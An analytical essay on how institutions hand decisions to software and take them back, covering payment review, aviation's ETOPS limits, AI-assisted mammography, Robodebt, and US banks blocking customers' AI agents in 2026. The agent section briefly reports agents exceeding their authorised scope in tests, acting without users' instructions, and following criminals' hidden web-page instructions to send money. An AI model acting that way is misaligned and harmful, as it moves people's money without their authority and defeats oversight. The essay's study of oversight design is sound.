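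The bank can look for kinds of error it has not thought to plant by having someone re-examine a random sample of approved payments without knowing who approved them or why. But random samples often miss rare errors. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong and the officer catches half of the errors, a sample of 1,000 approved payments has about a 95% chance of containing no wrong payments.

The bank can do better by taking more of its sample from risky payments. In the earlier example, the riskiest 1% of payments contained 60% of the errors, so 1,000 approved payments from that group would contain about three errors. The bank should still check some lower-risk payments, because otherwise it would never discover a new kind of fraud that its risk scores had missed. It should also sample the warnings that staff override, which Citigroup's managers had not done.

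No general figure exists for how many payments an officer can review in a day, but a bank can find its own limit by giving officers different caseloads and planting similar forgeries in each. If officers catch 50% of the forgeries at 60 payments a day and 30% at 120, the larger caseload stops more errors in total, assuming errors are equally common in both, because the number of payments doubles while the catch rate falls by less than half. The lower catch rate may be acceptable for routine payments. For a $20 million transfer, the bank should care more about the chance of catching an error in that payment, and so should keep the caseload low.

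### Whether a second approver helps

Many banks require two people to approve a large payment. If each catches 50% of errors and they work independently, together they catch 75%, because only a quarter of the errors get past both. The second approver adds only 25 percentage points, half as much as the first. On the earlier figures, her review therefore pays for itself only if the possible loss is above about $208,000, compared with $104,000 for the first. If either approver can refuse a payment, two also block nearly twice as many honest payments as one.

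The gain disappears if each relies on the other. Suppose that both officers check less carefully because someone else is checking too, and each now catches only 25% of errors. Together they catch about 44%, which is worse than one careful officer. With these figures, the break-even catch rate is 29% each:

1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.50.

The cases in this section show how extra people can fail to help. Citigroup had two monitoring teams, and neither stopped the order. At Zurich, three colleagues besides the technicians were in the control room, including a manager who was there to support the controller. The controller did not know what their tasks were. Bybit's approvers all relied on software that the thieves had tampered with. But people investigate such cases because the checks failed, and they rarely write reports when a second approver spots a forgery, so these cases can't show how often a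 second approver helps.

A bank can measure this by sending some planted forgeries to one officer and others to two. It can also make the two officers more independent by giving them different tasks, such as examining the invoice and phoning the supplier, and by hiding each officer's decision from the other until both have decided. An officer who sees her colleague's signature on a form may simply sign it too.

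Requiring two approvers also makes it harder for a dishonest employee to steal, because she would need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague. This can justify adding a second approver even if that person catches few honest mistakes, provided that neither approver can use the other's password to approve a payment.

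## Handing a decision over in stages and taking it back

A bank that mistrusts its payment software can test that mistrust if it decides in advance what evidence would change its mind. It can first run the software alongside its officers without letting it release payments, then let it release small payments alone, and raise the limit each time its record passes a set threshold. The bank should also decide in advance what would make it lower the limit again.

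The bank can work out the thresholds from the earlier example, in which each review costs $5.20 and catches half of the errors. Reviewing a $5,000 payment pays for itself only if the software gets more than about 1 in 480 such payments wrong. By the rule of three, the bank needs to see about 1,440 such payments without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 480.

| Possible loss | Error rate below which review isn't worth its cost | Error-free payments needed |
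|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | about 1 in 480 | about 1,440 |
| $100,000 | about 1 in 9,600 | about 28,800 |
| $20 million | about 1 in 1.9 million | about 5.7 million |

Each record has to come from payments of roughly the size being considered. The bank could collect the first two records while its officers still make every decision. It will never collect the third, so based on these figures an officer should keep deciding its largest transfers.

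If the thresholds are fixed in advance, a manager who wants savings can't treat a short clean record as enough, and one who dislikes the software can't ask for more evidence every time it passes. If a manager can't name any record that would satisfy her, her objection may have nothing to do with accuracy. She may, for instance, want a person to answer for the decision, in which case she should argue for that directly.

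### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Aviation regulators have handed over authority in this way for decades. US airlines could once fly twin-engine planes only within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, because everyone on board would depend on the remaining engine if one failed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first made exceptions for the Caribbean in 1977. In 1985, it set out how airlines could get permission to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. This opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine planes (Chiles, 2007, *ETOPS Redefined*). The rules became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The FAA (2007) describes the later steps and the conditions for each.

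| Limit | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No rate given | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | A year with that type of plane and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific | 0.02 | Approval for 180 minutes |
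| Longer, on more routes | 2007 | 0.01 | Further conditions |

At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutting down during a two-hour flight to an airport. At a rate of 0.02, the chance over three hours is about 1 in 17,000. Airlines therefore got the extra hour only with engines reliable enough to make the longer diversion safer than the shorter one had been.

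Planes lose both engines too rarely for anyone to measure the rate directly, but single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged a combination of plane and engine. Engines that just met the standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would shut down about five times in that period. Similarly, a bank could count how often a limit or an officer stopped a wrong payment proposed by its software, instead of waiting for a $20 million loss.

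Manufacturers also had to identify the cause of each shutdown and list the repairs that would prevent another. Airlines had to plan for diversions as well as try to avoid them, for example by making sure the system for putting out cargo fires would last until the plane landed.

For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route to approval that did not require a service record. The manufacturer instead had to show through analysis and testing that the new plane was free of earlier planes' design flaws. A bank might likewise accept good test evidence in place of some live experience, but it would need to understand why earlier software had failed.

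Engines improved as the limits rose. The FAA once thought the industry could not get shutdown rates below 0.02, but by 2007 they were 0.01 or lower. Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA credits its own rules with much of the improvement because they pushed manufacturers and airlines to fix the causes of shutdowns. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but the rules gave companies a strong commercial incentive.

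### Taking permission back

By 2018, some Boeing 787s were allowed to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. In April of that year, the FAA cut this to 140 minutes for planes with certain Rolls-Royce engines, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Several of these engines had failed, and inspections had found cracked blades in others.

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes engines in which high thrust, in some conditions, made certain blades vibrate, which could eventually break them. When one engine fails, the pilots increase the thrust on the other, so one failure made a second more likely. A low rate of single failures was therefore no longer good evidence that the plane would keep one engine running.

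The FAA gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals and didn't wait for public comments. It called the order interim because the manufacturer was working on a repair. The limit fell because of a specific fault, and airlines knew what had to happen before it could rise again.

An airline doesn't lose its permission just because its shutdown rate is high, since a single shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. Ten twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps the airline above a limit of 0.01 for twelve months. A fleet of 100 planes flying the same hours could have seven shutdowns and stay below it. The airline first investigates each shutdown and tells the FAA what it is doing to prevent another. The FAA considers further action only if more shutdowns suggest that these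 corrections aren't enough. It may then reduce or revoke permission if the shutdowns have a common cause or come from a wider problem in how the airline runs its extended flights.

A bank faces the same problem when it sets a rule for taking authority back. Suppose its software releases 10,000 payments a month and the bank accepts an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If the bank suspends the software after any month with four or more errors, it will suspend software that still meets the accepted rate about once every four years. If the true rate rises to 5 in 10,000, the bank has about a 74% chance of detecting the change in the first month. Lowering the threshold to two errors would make detection more likely, but the bank would then suspend acceptable software about once every four months.

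The bank needs a stricter rule for errors that can repeat. One forged invoice that exploits a weakness in the software is reason enough to stop using the software at once, while four unrelated misread invoices in a month may be bad luck.

Handing over decisions in stages is harder for payments than for engines because errors take longer to discover. Pilots usually notice a shutdown immediately, while a customer may report a wrong payment weeks later. The bank should wait for late reports before it counts a month as free of errors.

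### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether the programme could drop some of those readings. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

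The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial AI system gave the images of each woman in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post.

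The trial therefore removed the second radiologist's reading for women who scored 1 to 9 and kept both readings for women with the highest score. Every woman still had at least one human reading, so the AI system never cleared anyone by itself.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. The extra cancers don't prove that screening improved, because some may have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

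HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers and 93. The 12% difference, which made headlines, amounts to 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it was.

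Other results support the new arrangement. epocrates reports that double reading caught 73.8% of cancers and that AI-supported screening caught significantly more. The other figures imply that AI-supported screening caught about 80%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI-supported screening did not find the extra cancers by sending more healthy women for further tests. The AI group also had 21% fewer large interval tumours and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types.

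Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider using AI-supported screening. That is a reasonable next step for this arrangement, but the trial tested only one system in one country. It also removed one reader and gave the remaining radiologist help at the same time, so a hospital that dropped the second reader without giving the first the same help could not rely on these results. A hospital that wanted AI to clear low-risk women without a radiologist could not rely on them either. It would have to run another trial and wait at least two years for the interval cancer results.

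### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners fly with two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed that during the cruise on long flights, one could sleep while the other flew alone with better automation. Pilots may already take naps of up to 45 minutes in their seats, but under the proposal one pilot would be alone for two hours or more.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. The researchers surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier work and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

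One reason is that a pilot may fall ill or become confused while alone. In an older simulator study, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs of this. Existing sensors can't match a person who sees a colleague sweating or making odd decisions. Software could look for illogical inputs, but pilots may make none for long periods of a cruise. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

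The pilot flying alone may also fall asleep. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. A colleague called from the rest area to help may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. When a plane suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before they can no longer think clearly.

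Nobody checks the solo pilot's decisions either. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot came back. The solo period planned for the experiments, two and a half hours, was also longer than healthy pilots go between toilet breaks, which is a little more than two hours on average.

More encouragingly, pilots usually found the workload comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as without one. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

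The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The study therefore shows that nobody has yet proved flying with one pilot at the controls to be safe enough, not that it is dangerous. This lack of proof is a good reason to refuse the change, because two-pilot flights are already very safe and the companies that want the change are best placed to supply the evidence. Waiting also costs little, since Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

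Before EASA reconsiders reduced crews, manufacturers would have to develop better cockpit systems and prove their value in ordinary flights with two pilots. This is the same first step as running payment software beside an officer, and it puts no passenger at risk from a missing pilot. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency doesn't expect to decide on reduced crews until the end of the decade.

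### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an institution removes human checks without such tests. From 2015, the government used it to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Before then, staff investigated when someone's reported income didn't match tax records, and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt largely removed that work. The government instead told people to explain the mismatch themselves, and often calculated a debt from their average income if they didn't provide enough evidence.

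Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Austaxpolicy points out that this assumed stable earnings, which many welfare recipients don't have. Students are especially likely to be affected, because the academic and tax years start and end at different times.

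Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 in each. She then finds work, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, so she received the correct amount and owes nothing. But averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by $450. The scheme would therefore calculate that she owed 13 × $450, or $5,850.

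The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Refunds could not undo all the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

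Robodebt began with a pilot, so starting small was not enough. The government had presented the scheme as a way to save money, and a false debt that someone paid looked like a saving. In a useful pilot, the government would have obtained payslips for a few hundred debts calculated by averaging income and counted how many of the debts were wrong. It could have decided beforehand to stop if more than, say, 5% were false. It could still have used software to find mismatches for staff to investigate, since some overpayments were real.

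The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging and that several oversight bodies had held inquiries. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep using the method on everyone else.

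The people affected also struggled to prove the scheme wrong. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips for that long. Too few people in government wanted to find out whether the method was sound. In her preface, reprinted by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" and found it remarkable how little interest there had been in making sure the scheme was legal.

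Even with a right of appeal, an institution needs a rule for stopping the whole system. It could require an independent review when, for example, more than a tenth of appeals succeed, or when two succeed because of the same fault. The reviewer should be able to suspend the system without the approval of whoever is counting on the savings.

### Keeping the skill to take over

An institution can take a decision back only if it still has people who can make it. After software has decided most payments for five years, experienced officers may have left and new ones may never have judged a difficult payment alone.

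Doctors in four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* how often these doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, when they worked without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the patients they examined unaided before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they examined unaided in the months after.

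The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the workload or the kind of patient examined without AI may also have changed. The study can't show that AI caused the whole fall, or that the fall would last. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may have helped doctors find more growths when it was on.

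Some skills seem to last longer than others. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who rarely flew by hand could mostly still control the plane and read its instruments. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. If payments work is similar, an officer may lose the ability to judge which transfers to block long before she forgets how to block them.

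People can also struggle to take over even when their skills are intact. In the EASA study, crews found it hard to work as a team again when a period of one pilot flying alone was interrupted, partly because the other pilot had not been following the flight. A payments officer who takes over from failed software would likewise need to know which payments it had released, which it was holding and what had gone wrong.

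The bank can keep officers in practice by giving them some payments to judge before they see the software's answer. If the software is more accurate, its decision can stand unless the officer finds something it missed, so that her practice doesn't lead to worse decisions for customers. At $5 each, 500 of these reviews a year would cost $2,500 per officer. The bank could also test officers on forgeries with the software switched off. If the team now catches only 25% of them, down from 50%, the bank should retrain its officers before it gives the software more authority.

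The bank also needs enough officers to take the decisions back. Suppose 20 officers reviewed 800 payments a day before the handover, and the bank keeps only two, who can review 80. If it switches the software off, the queue will grow by 720 payments a day. The bank should decide beforehand which payments the two officers would review first and whether the rest would wait, go out under a low limit or go through an older system it has kept working. The older system may be enough for small, recoverable payments, but a $20 million transfer needs an officer who has recently judged large transfers.

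## Outdated mistrust or sound caution in the US banks that restricted AI agents

In October 2026, large US banks had to decide how much authority to give software they had neither chosen nor tested. In early September, Meta had released Muse, an AI agent that browses, fills in forms and buys things for its user. It soon topped the app download charts, and OpenAI followed with an agent called Dots. Some customers gave agents their bank passwords so that the agents could manage their money. A bank can hand decisions to its own payment software in stages, but an agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can from the first day.

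### What the banks did

JPMorgan Chase announced its position first, on 13 October, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for customers and for the bank. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, the bank doesn't let third parties obtain customers' passwords and log in for them. Agents can still read data such as balances through Plaid, a company that passes account data to apps with the customer's permission. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that they can't send money or pay bills.

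A day later, Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, told analysts that the company was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients, Pan (2026) reports in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Wurster also told Bloomberg this happened ten to twenty times a week for the major agents. Citigroup took the same position on 16 October.

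From 24 November, Wells Fargo may instead treat a request sent through an AI tool as if the customer had made it (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The bank can also block particular tools. National Law Review (2026) reports that, under the new terms, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank accepts no duty to monitor what the agents do.

| Institution | Can an outside agent log in and move money? | What the institution still permits | Who bears the loss if an agent gets in and makes a mistake |
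|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Reading data through connectors such as Plaid | The customer, under new terms |
| Charles Schwab | No | Read-only connections, which it is still building | Unsettled, according to its chief executive |
| Citigroup | No | Limited reading of data through approved providers | The customer, since November |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, unless the bank blocks the tool | Agents acting at the customer's risk | The customer |

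Other banks soon took similar steps. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, although it told Axios it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that PNC's terms from December forbid agents from making transactions without the bank's specific permission, and that Ally and Citizens warned customers that they may be held responsible for what their agents do.

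Bank of America also limited agents' access, but its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described a less complete ban. He said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. An agent could then prepare a payment for the customer to approve.

Blocking an agent stops the payment, while a term that makes the customer liable for the agent lets the payment go out and determines who loses the money. The term doesn't discourage the payment either, because the customer may have accepted it months earlier and sees no warning when the agent pays. National Law Review suggests that banks show the term in their app when a customer is probably connecting an agent.

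If an agent gets past JPMorgan's block on AI agents, the customer who gave it access bears all the losses, even from actions nobody intended, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article on the new terms. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup's customers also bear the loss if someone hacks the agent.

Courts may not enforce these terms. Federal law limits consumers' losses from electronic transfers they didn't authorise, and Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bank's warning doesn't automatically override that protection. But the protection may not cover agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, points to a gap when a consumer gives someone else a card or password. The law generally treats what that person does as authorised until the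 consumer tells the bank otherwise, and it was not written with software in mind.

Under Wells Fargo's terms, Realtid reports, customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. The bank explains that customers can withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't see them do it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if customers can prove they told the agent to stop but it carries on anyway. Lawyers expect disputes like this to reach the courts, according to *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026).

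### Doubts about judgement and doubts about authority

Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a better rate for her savings, and it moves $30,000 to a sound bank that pays 4%. The choice may be excellent, but she may have wanted only a recommendation. Her bank could doubt the agent's judgement (its ability to choose well) or its authority (whether she gave it permission to act).

A bank can test an agent's judgement by comparing its errors with people's, but it can't learn from that comparison whether a particular customer wanted a particular payment. Even an agent that never picked a bad savings account would have no right to move money that its user had only asked it to look at.

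When a customer gives an AI agent her password, the bank will find it very hard to check what she has authorized. National Law Review explains that an agent using a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank. It has the same permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. The customer may also have helped it past the extra security checks that are supposed to prove she is there. If $30,000 leaves the account, the bank can't tell whether she asked for the transfer, the agent misunderstood her, or a criminal took control of the agent.

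Customers may not know exactly what they have authorised. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than every click, Realtid reports. The instruction "Get me a better return" could cover opening a new account, selling shares or closing a savings plan with a penalty. A human adviser would probably check with the customer first. An agent might too, but the bank has no way to make sure it does.

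Fraud can turn doubts about an agent's judgement into doubts about whether its payments are authorised. If an agent misjudges a web page and follows a criminal's hidden instructions to send money, it makes a payment that nobody with authority over the account requested. In tests earlier in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also exceeded their authorised scope without criminal interference, so Dimon's fear of "rogue agents" had some basis.

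There is much less evidence of trouble in actual bank accounts. Axios reported that some agents had phoned banks' call centres or seemed to act without their users' instructions, but Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The investor David Sacks, quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), argued that most of the activity came from customers who had shared their passwords, and that none of it was a cyberattack. If he is right, the banks had found unapproved access rather than theft, but a bank can still reasonably refuse access that it can't distinguish from theft.

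### The fear of losing cheap deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could constantly compare interest rates and move customers' money to wherever it earns most. Pan reports that Apollo compared checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, with some online accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%.

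A customer with $10,000 in an average checking account earns about $10 a year. An agent that moved the money could earn her between $330 and $500. Her bank would then have to replace a very cheap source of money for its loans with a more expensive one.

National Law Review cites an estimate that agents could cost banks $47 billion a year in this way. If banks lost the whole difference between those interest rates, customers would have to move about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion to cause that loss. A great many people would have to trust agents with their savings, and so far few do. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Wired that most people don't know what agents are, according to Realtid.

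Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear "completely overdone". He said customers have long been able to move their money to a better rate quickly online. But most of them haven't bothered, and an agent could do it for them with no effort. Scharf also had a reason to reassure investors, because this concern had put pressure on bank shares in September. His bank's behaviour is fairly consistent with his words, since Wells Fargo is the only one of the four that still lets agents in.

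JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The bank therefore doesn't object to all software that moves customers' money. It has a good reason to treat Smart Cash differently from Muse, because it knows how its own tool works and can switch it off. It also has a self-interested reason if Smart Cash keeps the money at JPMorgan while Muse might send it to a competitor.

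If deposits moved very fast, others besides banks could suffer. Sløk called this danger an "agentic bank run". In an ordinary bank run, people withdraw their money because they fear that the bank will fail. But if millions of people used the same agent and it found a better rate elsewhere, even a healthy bank could lose a large share of its deposits within hours. That would be a reason to limit how fast agents can move money, but not to stop customers from using them to get a better rate.

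### The case for the agents and their users

The money belongs to the customer, and she may manage it better with help. People forget bills, pay for subscriptions they no longer use and leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. If an agent would save a customer $400 a year, a ban costs her that amount, and her bank's fraud figures don't include the loss.

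A bank could also support agents without accepting shared passwords. Sacks argues that banks should move towards agents that customers direct, and cites American Express, which Muse's users can connect to through an authorised link that lets them grant, limit and withdraw access. Sacks defends the agents but accepts much of what the banks did, agreeing that full access with a customer's password is riskier and that read-only access is a sensible step for now.

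Developers are offering some safeguards. National Law Review reports that Meta is working on Poppy, a protocol that would signal to companies when an agent is acting for a customer. Meta also gives Muse users free coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for losses and other problems, according to Cybernews. That might cover a wrong purchase, but only a small part of a $30,000 transfer to a thief.

PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase. Moynihan wants something similar, so some banks and their customers may disagree more about who should build the agent than about who should approve a payment.

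### What regulators expect

On 15 October, two days after Dimon spoke, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final practices for using AI in finance. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the board's decisions aren't legally binding. But boards and supervisors are likely to treat the practices as a guide to what a careful firm does.

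The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a firm should base the level of oversight on how important and risky the use is, how independently the AI acts, how complex it is and how well people can explain what it does.

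The June draft gave human approval for transactions above certain amounts as an example of a trigger, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A fixed amount is a crude trigger on its own, and the factors in the final version would let a bank consider other risks too.

The draft had also suggested that firms adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the FSB dropped this idea. It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB adds that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or instructions. An agent's good record may therefore be a less reliable guide to its future behaviour than a clerk's.

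The FSB wrote its practices for AI that financial firms adopt, but the same reasoning helps with JPMorgan's block, which applies to agents that its customers adopt. Triggers based on risk would let an agent pay a $40 phone bill but make it ask before sending $30,000 to a new account. These triggers work only if the bank can tell that an agent is making the request, which is a better argument for giving agents a separate login than for sharing passwords or banning agents permanently. The FSB also asks firms to weigh the risks of not adopting AI, which include becoming less competitive and less able to detect cyberattacks.

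Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan special rules for AI and would apply its existing ones, which require firms to work toward good outcomes for their customers. In January 2026, it asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to lead a review of how AI could change retail finance. Neither step settles who pays when a customer's AI agent makes a mistake.

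In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In a more recent survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which Khaleej Times reported in June 2026, 52% of respondents in the financial sector were using AI agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots. These figures don't measure how fast autonomy has grown, because the first survey counted uses of AI and the second counted respondents, and an agent may still need a person's approval.

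Banks are also cautious about their own agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has said longer-running agents are not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. This supports the bank's claim that it worries about security, since it gains nothing by holding back its own software.

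### Whether the banks suffer from algorithm aversion

Someone who thinks the banks' mistrust is outdated might accuse them of algorithm aversion. The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example of how well business students would do, and earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

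Higher stakes seem to make this worse. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) described serious situations, such as reading medical scans, and trivial ones, such as choosing recipes. Participants knew that in every situation the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and a human expert 60%. They still gave up this extra accuracy more often in the serious situations, where errors would matter most, by rejecting the algorithm.

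People can also favor advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people the same advice on estimates and forecasts, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The advice influenced people more when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect was weaker when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

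A banker with thirty years' experience may dismiss an agent too quickly, while a customer who gives Muse her password after a week of good restaurant bookings may trust it too much. In the hiring experiment, participants who followed a biased AI made a mistake much more like the customer's than the banker's.

These experiments can't show that the banks are biased. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, rejecting the algorithm was a mistake because everyone knew the algorithm was better. Nobody has figures like 70% and 60% for Muse and the people who use it. Under the cost formula, a bank that doesn't know the error rate should also be more cautious as the possible loss rises. An outside observer therefore couldn't distinguish sound caution from algorithm aversion.

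The experiments also tested individuals, usually with small sums at stake. A bank decides through committees that consult lawyers and fraud data and answer to regulators. This process could correct or entrench an executive's bias, and a laboratory study of individuals can't show which. But the experiments do suggest a bias to watch for. News of agents breaking into Hugging Face in July may have affected bankers much as a model's visible mistakes affected the participants in 2015, making one dramatic failure count for more than a long record. The remedy is to ask the banks for that record.

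### Five questions for the banks

Five questions can help separate outdated mistrust from sound caution. Have the banks measured human error? Do they hold people to the same standard as AI agents? Does the restriction fit the stated risk? Have they said what evidence would lead them to change it? Who gains from it?

The banks have not shown that agents make more mistakes than people, and their October statements included no error rate for either. Agents should be compared with customers, not payments officers, because an agent takes over the customer's job. Customers mistype account numbers, miss deadlines and send money to scammers. An agent might make all three mistakes less often, or it might fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a person.

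If Schwab blocks an agent before it can act, the bank also can't learn whether the transfer would have been correct. A lender has the same problem, because it never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even if Schwab let all of these attempts through, at 20 payments a week it would need about 17 months to collect the 1,440 error-free payments that the earlier example required before dropping review of $5,000 payments, and about 28 years to collect the 28,800 required for $100,000 payments. The banks would learn faster by pooling their results or by running a trial in which volunteers' agents made small payments and the bank refunded any mistakes.

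The banks hold people to the same standard as AI agents in one important respect. JPMorgan's rule against logging in with a customer's password applies to all third parties, and a bank spokesperson said that customers shouldn't share their passwords with anyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

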